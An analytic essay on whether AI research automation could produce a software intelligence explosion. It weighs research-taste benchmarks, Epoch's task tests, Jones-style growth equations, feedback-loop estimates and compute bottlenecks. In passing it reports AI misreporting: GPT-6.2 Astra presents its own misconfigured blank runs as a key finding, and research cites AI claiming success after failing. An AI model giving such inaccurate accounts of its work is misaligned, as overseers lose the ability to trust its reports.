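An AI that reasoned better than anyone alive but knew only what people knew a thousand years ago could not do research for an AI company. It could work out a lot of mathematics for itself, but it would not know what a computer chip is.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had one part for knowledge and another for reasoning. Its policy network, trained on the games of strong human players, could suggest good moves from the current position alone. Its tree search then explored how the game might continue after each suggestion, and could find a better move than the network's first choice. The search needed the network to narrow down the possibilities to the few worth exploring, because if every position allows 200 moves, there are 1.6 billion ways to play the next four.

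DeepMind's later Go programs joined the network and the search in a loop. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search chose, so the network could immediately suggest moves that had once taken a long search to find. The next search started from these better suggestions and found even better moves, which the network then learned from.

This also gives a way to tell the two abilities apart in a machine. Its crystallized intelligence is how well it does when it answers almost immediately, and its fluid intelligence is how much better it does when it thinks for as long as is practical.

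Developers create a similar loop when they train language models on reasoning that led to correct answers. An AI that did original research could add its own discoveries to the training data. Most rounds would add knowledge without changing how the AI reasons, though the new knowledge would occasionally lead to a better method of reasoning. AI could therefore make a great deal of progress while its reasoning stayed at about human level.

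The loop only works with feedback, though. The rules of Go determine who has won, but in research someone has to judge whether a result is right and whether it matters. Today's models already know more than any single researcher, so a lack of knowledge probably wouldn't make premise 1 fail. But they could still fall short at choosing what to work on, judging results, or learning from months of work.

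### Choosing what to work on

*TastyBench*, an attempt to measure research taste in language models, separates strategic taste, which is choosing a research question, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to pursue it. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to pick better questions. Few human researchers pick better questions than the leaders of their field, so this is a high standard.

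*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests strategic taste in AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions, most of which it had derived from real proposals by people. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one of these researchers was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Models have to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

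Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Random guessing on the 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, and every other model they tested fell in that range. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, newer models did no better than chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

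The difference between 60% and 77% matters more than it may seem. Suppose a company uses a six-round knockout tournament to look for the best of 64 proposals. A judge who is right 77% of the time in each round will find the best proposal in 21% of tournaments. A judge who is right 60% of the time will find it in 5%, and flipping a coin would find it in under 2%.

*TASTE* measures agreement with people, not whether the research would have worked. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with their colleagues' preferences only 53% of the time. A reader of the paper's online summary calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and suspected that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

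Some of the models' errors also look like biases. In the full paper, Baig and colleagues report that swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave to its preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although the instructions said not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. That is plausible, but there is no sign of it yet in the November results.

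### Designing experiments and judging results

AI does much better when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from them in eight open-ended tasks typical of AI research. (TasteVal is unrelated to TASTE.) The model only plans. A separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs the experiments and reports the results, so models gain no advantage from being better at programming.

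Sherburn compared how much computing power models and people needed to reach the same score. At least two of 24 experts tried each task, and the best attempt set the human standard. Opus 5.5 could match that standard with about 43% of the computing power, a multiplier of 2.3. The true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37, but the model is slightly ahead even at the low end. A run by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as one by a person.

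By this measure, the best models' taste in experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but their final scores have kept doubling about every 15 months. The two trends probably differ because each extra experiment adds less to the score than the last, so matching a small lead in score takes a lot of extra computing power. The faster trend in taste matters more where computing power is scarce.

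The models could use a score to track their progress on these tasks. Much of the work at a research organisation has no such score. Epoch AI tested models on work that its own staff do, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders checked the results against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

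*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one task, Astra had to run a small trial experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their answers so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A person who can solve hard puzzles might also set the limit too low, but would probably wonder why so many answers were blank.

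Epoch had removed the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 already did it well enough, so the scores understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the November round. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, a large gain in one month if the grading was equally strict both times. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

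Fluid reasoning doesn't easily explain the 17-point gap between the two models. Astra scores slightly higher on ARC-AGI-3, and the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Something that neither measure captures makes one model much better at Epoch's work.

Poor judgement of results would be especially damaging if AI learns from its own discoveries. If one finding in ten is wrong and nobody notices, work that rests on ten findings has only about a 35% chance of being free of error. People make such mistakes too, but their colleagues often discover them when trying to build on the results. AI systems could check each other in the same way if they don't all share blind spots.

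### Learning over months

A researcher who has spent six months on a problem remembers which ideas failed and has some sense of why. A language model's training normally ends before its work begins, so it relies on its notes and whatever fits in the current session. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in 2025. Better notes and summaries have helped since then, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

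Research agents can get stuck in longer projects. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) reports that when the same agent worked on the same task several times, its runs stopped improving at very different scores, and a lot of extra computing power did not close the gaps. Each run kept producing solutions that resembled its earlier ones, staying within a region that Papailiopoulos calls an "idea basin".

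The remedy was to split a run into several copies from time to time. Each copy kept the files from the earlier work but started with an empty conversation. After a fixed period, the agent continued from the copy with the highest score. Across 13 research and engineering tasks, some of which took days, this method scored 66% higher than a single long run and 44% higher than the best of several independent runs, using the same total computing power.

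In this experiment, the agent did better when it regularly forgot its conversation. The record of what it had tried seems to have given it useful information but also kept it stuck. Forgetting was a simple fix, which suggests that an AI can make progress for several days without a human kind of memory. The result doesn't show that this would work for months, and the fix also requires a score for picking the best copy.

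### Research as search and recombination

A large part of AI research is routine. People clean data, fix bugs and try many variations of a method that already works. An AI with broad knowledge and no need for sleep can do much of this without solving very unfamiliar problems.

Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run AI across many chips. Experiments will then be much easier to run, and good ideas will matter more relative to good software. But Lambert does not expect this to make the models dramatically different in kind. On this view, automating routine work speeds up research but doesn't supply the ideas that an intelligence explosion would need.

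The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, thinks that search and recombination can supply the ideas as well. He starts from mathematics, where models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and in 2026 OpenAI's system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel attributes such results to enormous persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields.

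The next step in the argument is that AI research rewards these abilities more than mathematics does. Mathematicians prove theorems largely to understand something, so a proof that brings no new concepts may disappoint them. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or the model smarter. Patel adds that deep learning has needed little new theory over the past 15 years. Testing a long list of minor changes to a training method could be extremely valuable, even though settling a long list of minor conjectures would do little for mathematics.

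His main example is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all of today's language models use. Earlier language networks mostly read one word at a time and passed information from each word to the next. The transformer uses attention, which lets each word draw directly on any other, so information travels further and the network can process many words in parallel during training. Patel reports AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many researchers had already recognised these advantages of attention. A tireless system that knew the whole literature might have combined the existing ideas sooner.

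The history mostly supports this. Researchers had used attention for translation since 2014. But two other standard parts of the transformer came later, residual connections in December 2015 and layer normalization in 2016, so someone inventing the transformer in mid-2015 would have needed substitutes for both.

It is also much easier to see afterwards which ideas belonged together. If the literature contained 1,000 techniques and testing a combination cost $10, testing every pair would cost about $5 million, which a large company could afford. Testing every group of three would cost about $1.7 billion, and the transformer combined more than three techniques. Even a very persistent searcher would need some sense of which combinations are promising.

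Data may offer easier gains. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel describes a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and to generate it artificially. Patel argues that people could do this work with no expertise beyond machine learning.

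This is better evidence than the mathematics example that an explosion might not need human-level fluid reasoning, because new proofs probably do require it. The mathematics example suggests that reasoning, knowledge and persistence can together accomplish a great deal, even without a talent for choosing questions.

### Who asks the questions

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord argues that this missing talent is a large part of mathematics. Machines took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century, and in the last 40 years software has taken over much of the work of rearranging formulas. Proof is next, but mathematicians also have to decide what to prove, and their most important work has been opening new fields.

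Good mathematicians somehow find important questions without going through the unimportant ones. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond, and simply worked through them all, would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out, because more mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. AI settled a well-known conjecture about it in May 2026, but people had posed the problem first.

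Ord also tries to quantify the value of a question. Suppose it takes 300 bits, or yes-or-no choices, to write down a theorem. The question of whether the theorem is true already contains 299 of them, and the answer supplies only the last. This shows how much information a good question contains, but it is a poor guide to effort, because finding the one-bit answer to a famous conjecture can take decades.

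His examples from geometry are more persuasive. Mathematicians came up with spaces of four or more dimensions, curved spaces and fractals in the nineteenth century. Someone could have explained the main ideas to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. Many people in that time had human-level fluid reasoning and all the knowledge they needed, but evidently that was not enough to make the ideas come quickly.

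Ord sees very little evidence either way on whether AI can do this kind of work, partly because there is no good test of whether a machine asks good questions. Without such a test, developers also have no obvious way to train the skill. He accepts that AI may acquire it soon.

Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this skill, and that AI companies need it less than mathematicians do. This is partly convincing, because an AI company already has a question that stays useful for years, which is how to make a model better for the same money, and its staff can supply more specific ones. The reply is weaker for the rare ideas that change what people try to improve, and nobody knows how much future progress depends on those.

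Cindy Wu, whom Patel answers in the later piece, objects that deciding what to measure is most of the work. If a company picks a poor measure, an AI that improves it may just learn to exploit the measure's flaws. Patel considers several measures sound, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen, which has guided pretraining for years, and how quickly a model masters a new video game. He also argues that a better learning method usually helps with far more than the task its inventors had in mind. Google's researchers developed the transformer for translation, for example, and it also worked for images.

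His second measure has already proved insufficient. GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score on the simple games of ARC-AGI-3, but it fell well short of the standard Epoch sets for its staff. A company that aimed only to master such games would have reached its target without building an automated researcher. The point about general learning methods is stronger because it doesn't depend on any one measure being right.

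### Where success can be checked

The most favourable result for Patel's view comes from research with clear targets. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a language model, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Working on one behaviour at a time, an agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip and used safety benchmark scores to decide what to try next. It also had to keep the model's general abilities mostly intact.

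For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same benchmarks. The AI agents' best methods beat the researchers' best. The agents' methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so they were not just tricks for raising particular scores. Agents that started from the researchers' ideas did no better than agents that started from their own.

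The comparison somewhat favours the machines, because it sets the best of their methods against what people could devise in a working day. That would matter little to a company, which wants the best method it can get and can let agents keep trying.

A clear score helps AI in two ways. In reinforcement learning, models get the most practice at tasks that a computer can mark. After training, a model can make many attempts and keep the best. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, 500 attempts will produce at least one success more than 99% of the time, and a reliable check will find it. Without that check, someone with good judgement has to pick the success out from hundreds of failures. TASTE measures a very similar skill, and the models were hardly better at it than chance.

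A measurable goal is not always enough, however. The agents that Owen and Bye tested also had one and ran experiments worth thousands of dollars, but they achieved only 15% of the gain that the human researchers' technique produced. One likely difference is that Chen and colleagues' agents could improve on known methods through many cheap trials, while matching a new technique required a particular good idea and more expensive tests. Owen and Bye also warn that AI will claim success at such research when it has failed.

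Premise 1 therefore looks false as a general statement on present evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra has as much fluid reasoning as current tests can detect, but it can't yet do a researcher's whole job. If choosing a research question also counts as fluid reasoning, applied to a much bigger problem than a game, then AI has not yet reached the human level that the claim assumes.

The claim could still hold if AI did only the research it can check and people did the rest. This is close to how Anthropic already works. The company estimates that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development in August, under human supervision. People would still have to choose the questions and judge the less clear-cut results, but one person with good taste could keep a very large number of agents busy.

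## Whether progress gets harder faster than AI gets better

Even if AI can do most of the research, premise 3 depends on whether AI adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find. Economists have a simple equation for comparing these two rates, but its inputs are very uncertain.

### An equation for research

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it gives the speed at which algorithmic efficiency improves:

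dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles whenever the computing power needed to reach a given ability halves. For example, developers in 2026 need about a 700th of the training time they needed in 2019 to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from that year. By this measure, A rose about 700-fold in seven years, or about nine and a half doublings. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A increases. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant that makes the units match.

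The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice, some researchers try the same idea at the same time, so λ is probably below 1. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress 52% faster, and ten times as many make it about four times as fast.

The exponent 1 − β describes how past progress affects further progress. The higher β (beta) is, the faster ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the team's percentage gain falls by 29% each time efficiency doubles. If β is 1, A drops out of the equation and the team adds the same amount every year. For example, efficiency might go from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, so the yearly percentage gain shrinks from 100% to 50% to 33%.

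In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that steady growth took more and more research in industries from farming to semiconductors. The eighteenfold rise in chip research that Thorstad cites against Bostrom comes from this paper.

But the same figure shows that ideas can get harder to find even while results grow much faster than research effort. An eighteenfold rise in research effort is a little over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. So each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the transistor count. This didn't cause an explosion in chip design, because doubling the transistors on a chip isn't equivalent to doubling the number of chip designers.

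### When AI supplies the labour

AI research could be different because better AI does add researchers. Suppose AI does all the research and the company's stock of chips stays fixed. If C is the computing power of those chips, the amount of AI labour is C × A, since doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting C × A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

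and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Only A changes on the right-hand side, so whether the growth rate rises or falls depends on the exponent λ − β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as AI improves. If the two are equal, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate. If β is larger, the growth rate falls.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the pace of progress by 1.52. Harder problems multiply it by 0.71. Progress is therefore 1.52 × 0.71, or about 1.07, times as fast as before the doubling, an increase of about 7%.

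Researchers usually express the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. They can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately, because when research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. By this measure, r for transistor counts was about 5.

Some papers use r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, instead of the ratio. Both are above 1 in exactly the same cases, but their values differ. In the example just given, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues state their basic condition in terms of the exponent.

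### How quickly progress speeds up

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes four months, which means an eightfold gain per year. This is between Epoch AI's sixfold estimate and the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues collect, which is tenfold. With λ = 0.6 throughout, the equation gives:

| β | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
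|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 11% longer | 25 months | 67 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | the same | 20 months | 40 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 17.5 months | 30 months |
| 0.3 | 2 | 19% shorter | 14 months | 19 months |

When r is 1.2, the acceleration is self-sustaining but slow. It saves two and a half months over the first five doublings, which people outside the company might not notice. The pace doubles only after ten doublings, when AI is about a thousand times as efficient as at the start. When r is 2, the pace doubles after three or four doublings.

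The equation gives infinite efficiency after about five years if r is 1.2 and after 21 months if r is 2. Real systems would reach some limit first. A modest r therefore produces a rapid explosion only if AI can become vastly more efficient than it is now.

Even r doesn't fully determine the acceleration. If λ were 0.3 and β 0.25, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling of efficiency would raise the pace by 3.5% instead of 7%.

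The starting speed matters at least as much as r. The table assumes that AI researchers begin at the pace people had already reached, whereas people who expect an explosion think automation would add a great deal of labour at once. Suppose it adds enough to multiply research labour by ten. With λ = 0.6, progress becomes four times as fast, so the first doubling takes one month. The first year then looks like this:

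| r | Doublings in the first year | Time these would take at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 2.7 years |
| 1 | 12 | 4 years |
| 1.2 | 23 | almost 8 years |
| 2 | no limit, since the equation reaches infinity within six months | – |

Even when r is 0.8, nearly three years of progress happen in one year. The pace then falls back to its old level after a little over two years. An r below 1 therefore doesn't rule out the everyday claim.

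These are best cases, because the equation leaves out experiments and sets no minimum length for a doubling. But each round of improvement takes time, which Ord calls a generation time, and some rounds can't be finished in a month.

### Estimating r from the past

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded in a March 2025 report that a software intelligence explosion was plausible, based on evidence about how efficiency had responded to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues report that, according to this evidence, AI software would not keep accelerating if research effort stayed the same, because ideas get harder to find, as they do in other fields. Acceleration is possible only because better AI can add to the research effort. The central estimates of r that Chan and colleagues cite, between 1.2 and 1.9, suggest that AI could add enough for progress to accelerate.

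A rough calculation shows where such numbers come from. The staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year. If staff grew 2.5-fold a year while algorithmic efficiency tripled, then

r = ln 3 ÷ ln 2.5 = 1.2

where ln is the natural logarithm, which turns yearly multiples into growth rates. But the estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The lowest of these combined with the fastest growth in staff gives an r of 0.4, and the highest combined with the slowest gives 3.3. In the earlier example, that is the difference between an acceleration that dies out and one that reaches infinity in a matter of months.

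Better data would narrow this range. Few companies publish how many researchers they employ, and their total headcount includes lawyers and salespeople. Companies also publish little about the computing power used to train models since 2024, which makes recent gains in efficiency hard to estimate.

Even with perfect records, researchers could not observe algorithmic efficiency directly. They usually estimate how much of a model's improvement came from extra computing power and attribute the rest to better algorithms, so gains from anything they leave out, such as better training data, are counted as algorithmic progress. Chips for experiments also became more plentiful as staff numbers grew, and some of the progress came from those extra chips. If researchers attribute all of it to staff, their estimate of r will be too high for a world in which AI labour grows and the supply of chips does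 not.

The gains may also depend on the size of the model. Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, at about 2.5-fold a year against 1.5-fold. They illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme formula, in which T is the computing power used for training:

ability = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 has no effect on ability. A researcher who studied only the years when T was growing would see steady gains from better algorithms and wrongly expect them to continue after T stopped growing.

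But companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they knew their models were about to get larger. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have reason to look for other kinds. The historical record can't show how many they would find.

It also offers little evidence on how AI effort compares with human effort. To use the past at all, Cunningham and colleagues have to assume that work by AI runs into diminishing returns at the same rate as work by people. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. They note that when AI agents optimise an algorithm on their own, their gains may quickly run out, which would mean a lower r. But an AI that knows the whole literature might find useful combinations that thousands of people missed.

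In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas used research budgets to study this question. They found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also fitted an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

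This is good evidence that β is above 0. It doesn't show that β is larger than λ, which would stop the acceleration. Costs per unit would also rise if r were 1.2 and people still did the research.

### How strong the loop is today

These estimates of r are most useful for predicting what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the acceleration is already self-sustaining while people still do much of the work. They follow an improvement in algorithms around the loop in three steps:

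loop strength = r × (effect of better AI on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI)

A loop strength above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration. The first step of the estimate counts people, experiments and the running of AI researchers together as research effort. Staff and chip numbers have both roughly tripled each year, so the estimate assumes that effort has too. It also assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which makes r exactly 1.

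Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Past models suggest that doubling computing power raises the ECI by about 4.5 points, and the researchers assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. For progress to sustain itself with r at 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, which is roughly a 15% increase per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if the switch had made its research about 15% more productive.

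There is almost no direct evidence on that last number, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. When Anthropic released its coding tool in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. The ECI of Anthropic's models rose by 16 points between then and Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.56. At that strength, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by about 48%, less than the 100% needed.

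Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, so they treat 9% as a generous number that still falls short. Their conclusion is less secure than this makes it sound, because the 15% threshold depends on efficiency tripling each year. Other estimates of algorithmic progress give very different thresholds if research effort still triples:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Productivity gain needed for each ECI point |
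|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If algorithmic progress is sixfold, as Epoch AI estimates, a productivity gain of 9% per point would put AI progress right at the threshold for sustaining itself, and if it is tenfold, the same gain would put AI progress past that threshold. The conclusion that AI progress was not self-sustaining in mid-2026 therefore depends partly on a cautious estimate of algorithmic progress.

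The 9% is also an average over more than a year, during which AI became much more useful to researchers. Suppose the first eight of the 16 points raised productivity by only 30%, and the last eight raised it from 1.3 times to four times its original level. Productivity would then have grown about 15% per point over the last eight, which is close to the threshold even if efficiency only triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect is growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

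Money could make up part of any shortfall. Better AI brings in more revenue or investment, which pays for the chips and data to improve AI further. In a fuller version of the model, these financial loops add to the loop through algorithms, so an algorithmic loop of 0.56 would need another 0.44 from money to reach 1. But financial loops are slower, because building and installing chips takes time. They make a long acceleration more likely but do little to fit years of progress into months.

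### Why Naam finds a much larger shortfall

In September 2026, Naam estimated that the loop was five to ten times too weak even to sustain itself. Using Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would need to be less than twice as strong to do so. Naam's chart of the loop's strength cites a model from the Elasticity Institute, which all of Cunningham's co-authors belong to, so the estimates are more likely to differ because of their inputs than because of a different theory.

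Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate how much research gains from better AI, and it gives a range similar to Naam's. They assume that a company divides its research budget among people, experiments and AI so that an extra dollar would bring the same benefit wherever it was spent. An input's share of spending then equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort grows when that input grows by 1%. If running AI researchers takes a tenth of the budget, 1% more AI labour adds about 0.1% to research effort.

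The other number needed is how much AI labour a better model is worth. Older estimates imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of an AI. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency, at 4.5 points, is then worth one to two doublings of the AI workforce. (The substitution of C × A for labour assumes exactly one doubling, so it is at the low end of this range.) The loop strength becomes

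1 × 0.1 × (1 to 2) = 0.1 to 0.2

where the first number is r and the second is AI's share of the budget. To reach 1, the loop would have to become five to ten times stronger. A budget share of about a tenth would therefore be enough to account for Naam's figure, though nobody outside the companies knows the real share.

The survey figure also falls in much the same range after one correction. A fourfold gain applies only to the tasks people do, and research also uses a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive multiplies total effort by the cube root of four, or about 1.6. The loop is then a little over five times too weak. Technical workers in a METR survey reported smaller gains, between 1.4-fold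 and twofold. With the same correction, a twofold gain leaves the loop almost 11 times too weak.

Naam's figure is therefore probably closer to the state of the loop in mid-2026 if algorithmic efficiency only tripled each year. If it rose tenfold a year, r would be about 2.1 and the five- to tenfold shortfall would shrink to between two- and fivefold.

An obvious weakness of the budget method is that the share spent on running AI can change very fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have been at most 1% at the start. A company that increases any kind of spending this quickly was probably spending too little on it before, and if so, the old share understated what AI could add to research.

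According to Smith, Naam also argues that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, that each increase in ability brings a smaller speed-up than the last, and that faster progress requires exponentially more chips and money. Naam saw no sign of acceleration, but that point has weakened since September, because METR concluded in November that progress at Anthropic had accelerated and that AI was responsible for most of it.

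Naam still expects AI to progress incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology, and he allows that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. Even a feedback loop five times too weak to sustain itself could produce several years of progress in one year if automation suddenly added a lot of labour.

A weak loop could also become strong even if ideas keep getting harder to find at the same rate. As AI does more of the research, its share of the budget rises, which strengthens the loop. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself once running AI researchers takes up between half and all of research spending. If r is 2, between a quarter and a half is enough. But the company would have to take the extra chips from experiments, so it may not be able to raise that share very far.

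## Whether computing power, data or human work would hold research back

If AI labour were the only thing research needed, progress would accelerate whenever r was above 1. But research also needs chips for experiments, data to train on, and people for whatever AI does badly. Premise 4 of the claim is that none of these will hold research back. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of chips stays fixed while the number of AI researchers multiplies, so whether progress accelerates depends heavily on how well extra researchers can make up for the lack of extra chips.

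### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can largely make up for a lack of the other. They are complements if neither is much use without the other, like taxis and taxi drivers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. If labour and experiments matter equally to begin with, a standard formula for combining them is

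research effort = (½ × experiments^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × labour^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of experiments times labour. Now let AI raise labour a thousandfold while the computing power for experiments stays the same:

| σ | Research effort | Research effort with unlimited labour | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times | 4 times |
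| 1 | 32 times | no limit | 8 times |
| 2 | 266 times | no limit | 29 times |

The last column allows for duplicated work by raising research effort to the power of 0.6, a plausible value of λ. At σ = 0.5, adding AI researchers can at most double research effort, however many are added. At σ = 2, the shortage of chips hardly matters.

The second row shows that inputs can be complements and still allow a large speedup. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers this value of σ and finds that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold. Even a fourfold speedup would fit four years of progress into each year it lasted.

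AI researchers also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments. If a company gave them half of its chips, and this raised labour a thousandfold, experiments would fall by half, and at σ = 0.5 research effort would be no higher than before. The company would do better to give them about 2% of its chips, which would still raise labour 44-fold and research effort 1.9-fold. If experiments and labour are strong complements, most of the millions of AI researchers that a company could run would add little to research effort.

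### What AI companies' spending shows

Nobody has measured σ for AI research directly. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, inferred it from how companies responded to prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies reacted by buying so much of it that chips took a growing share of their research budgets, then chips were probably replacing labour. The equation is

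ln(computing power per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing power)

Whitfill and Wu fitted it to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database and chip prices from rental rates. Wages came from company accounts where available, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.

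The estimated σ was 2.58, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version that replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

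A made-up example shows how the same behaviour can produce both answers. Computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company buys a hundred times as much of it per employee. Purchases have risen by the square of the price change, so σ is 2 when measured using computing power. Over the same period, the company's largest training run also grows a hundredfold, so a full-size experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company still runs as many of these experiments per employee as before. It hasn't replaced any of them with labour, so σ is 0 when measured using full-size experiments.

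The choice between the two versions matters because the conditions for a software intelligence explosion depend on σ. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, an explosion needs only the usual condition that r is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as AI improves, and people could then produce one without any AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

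They don't say which version is right. The first has better data. But if it were correct, adding the size of the largest training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate, yet the estimate changed completely.

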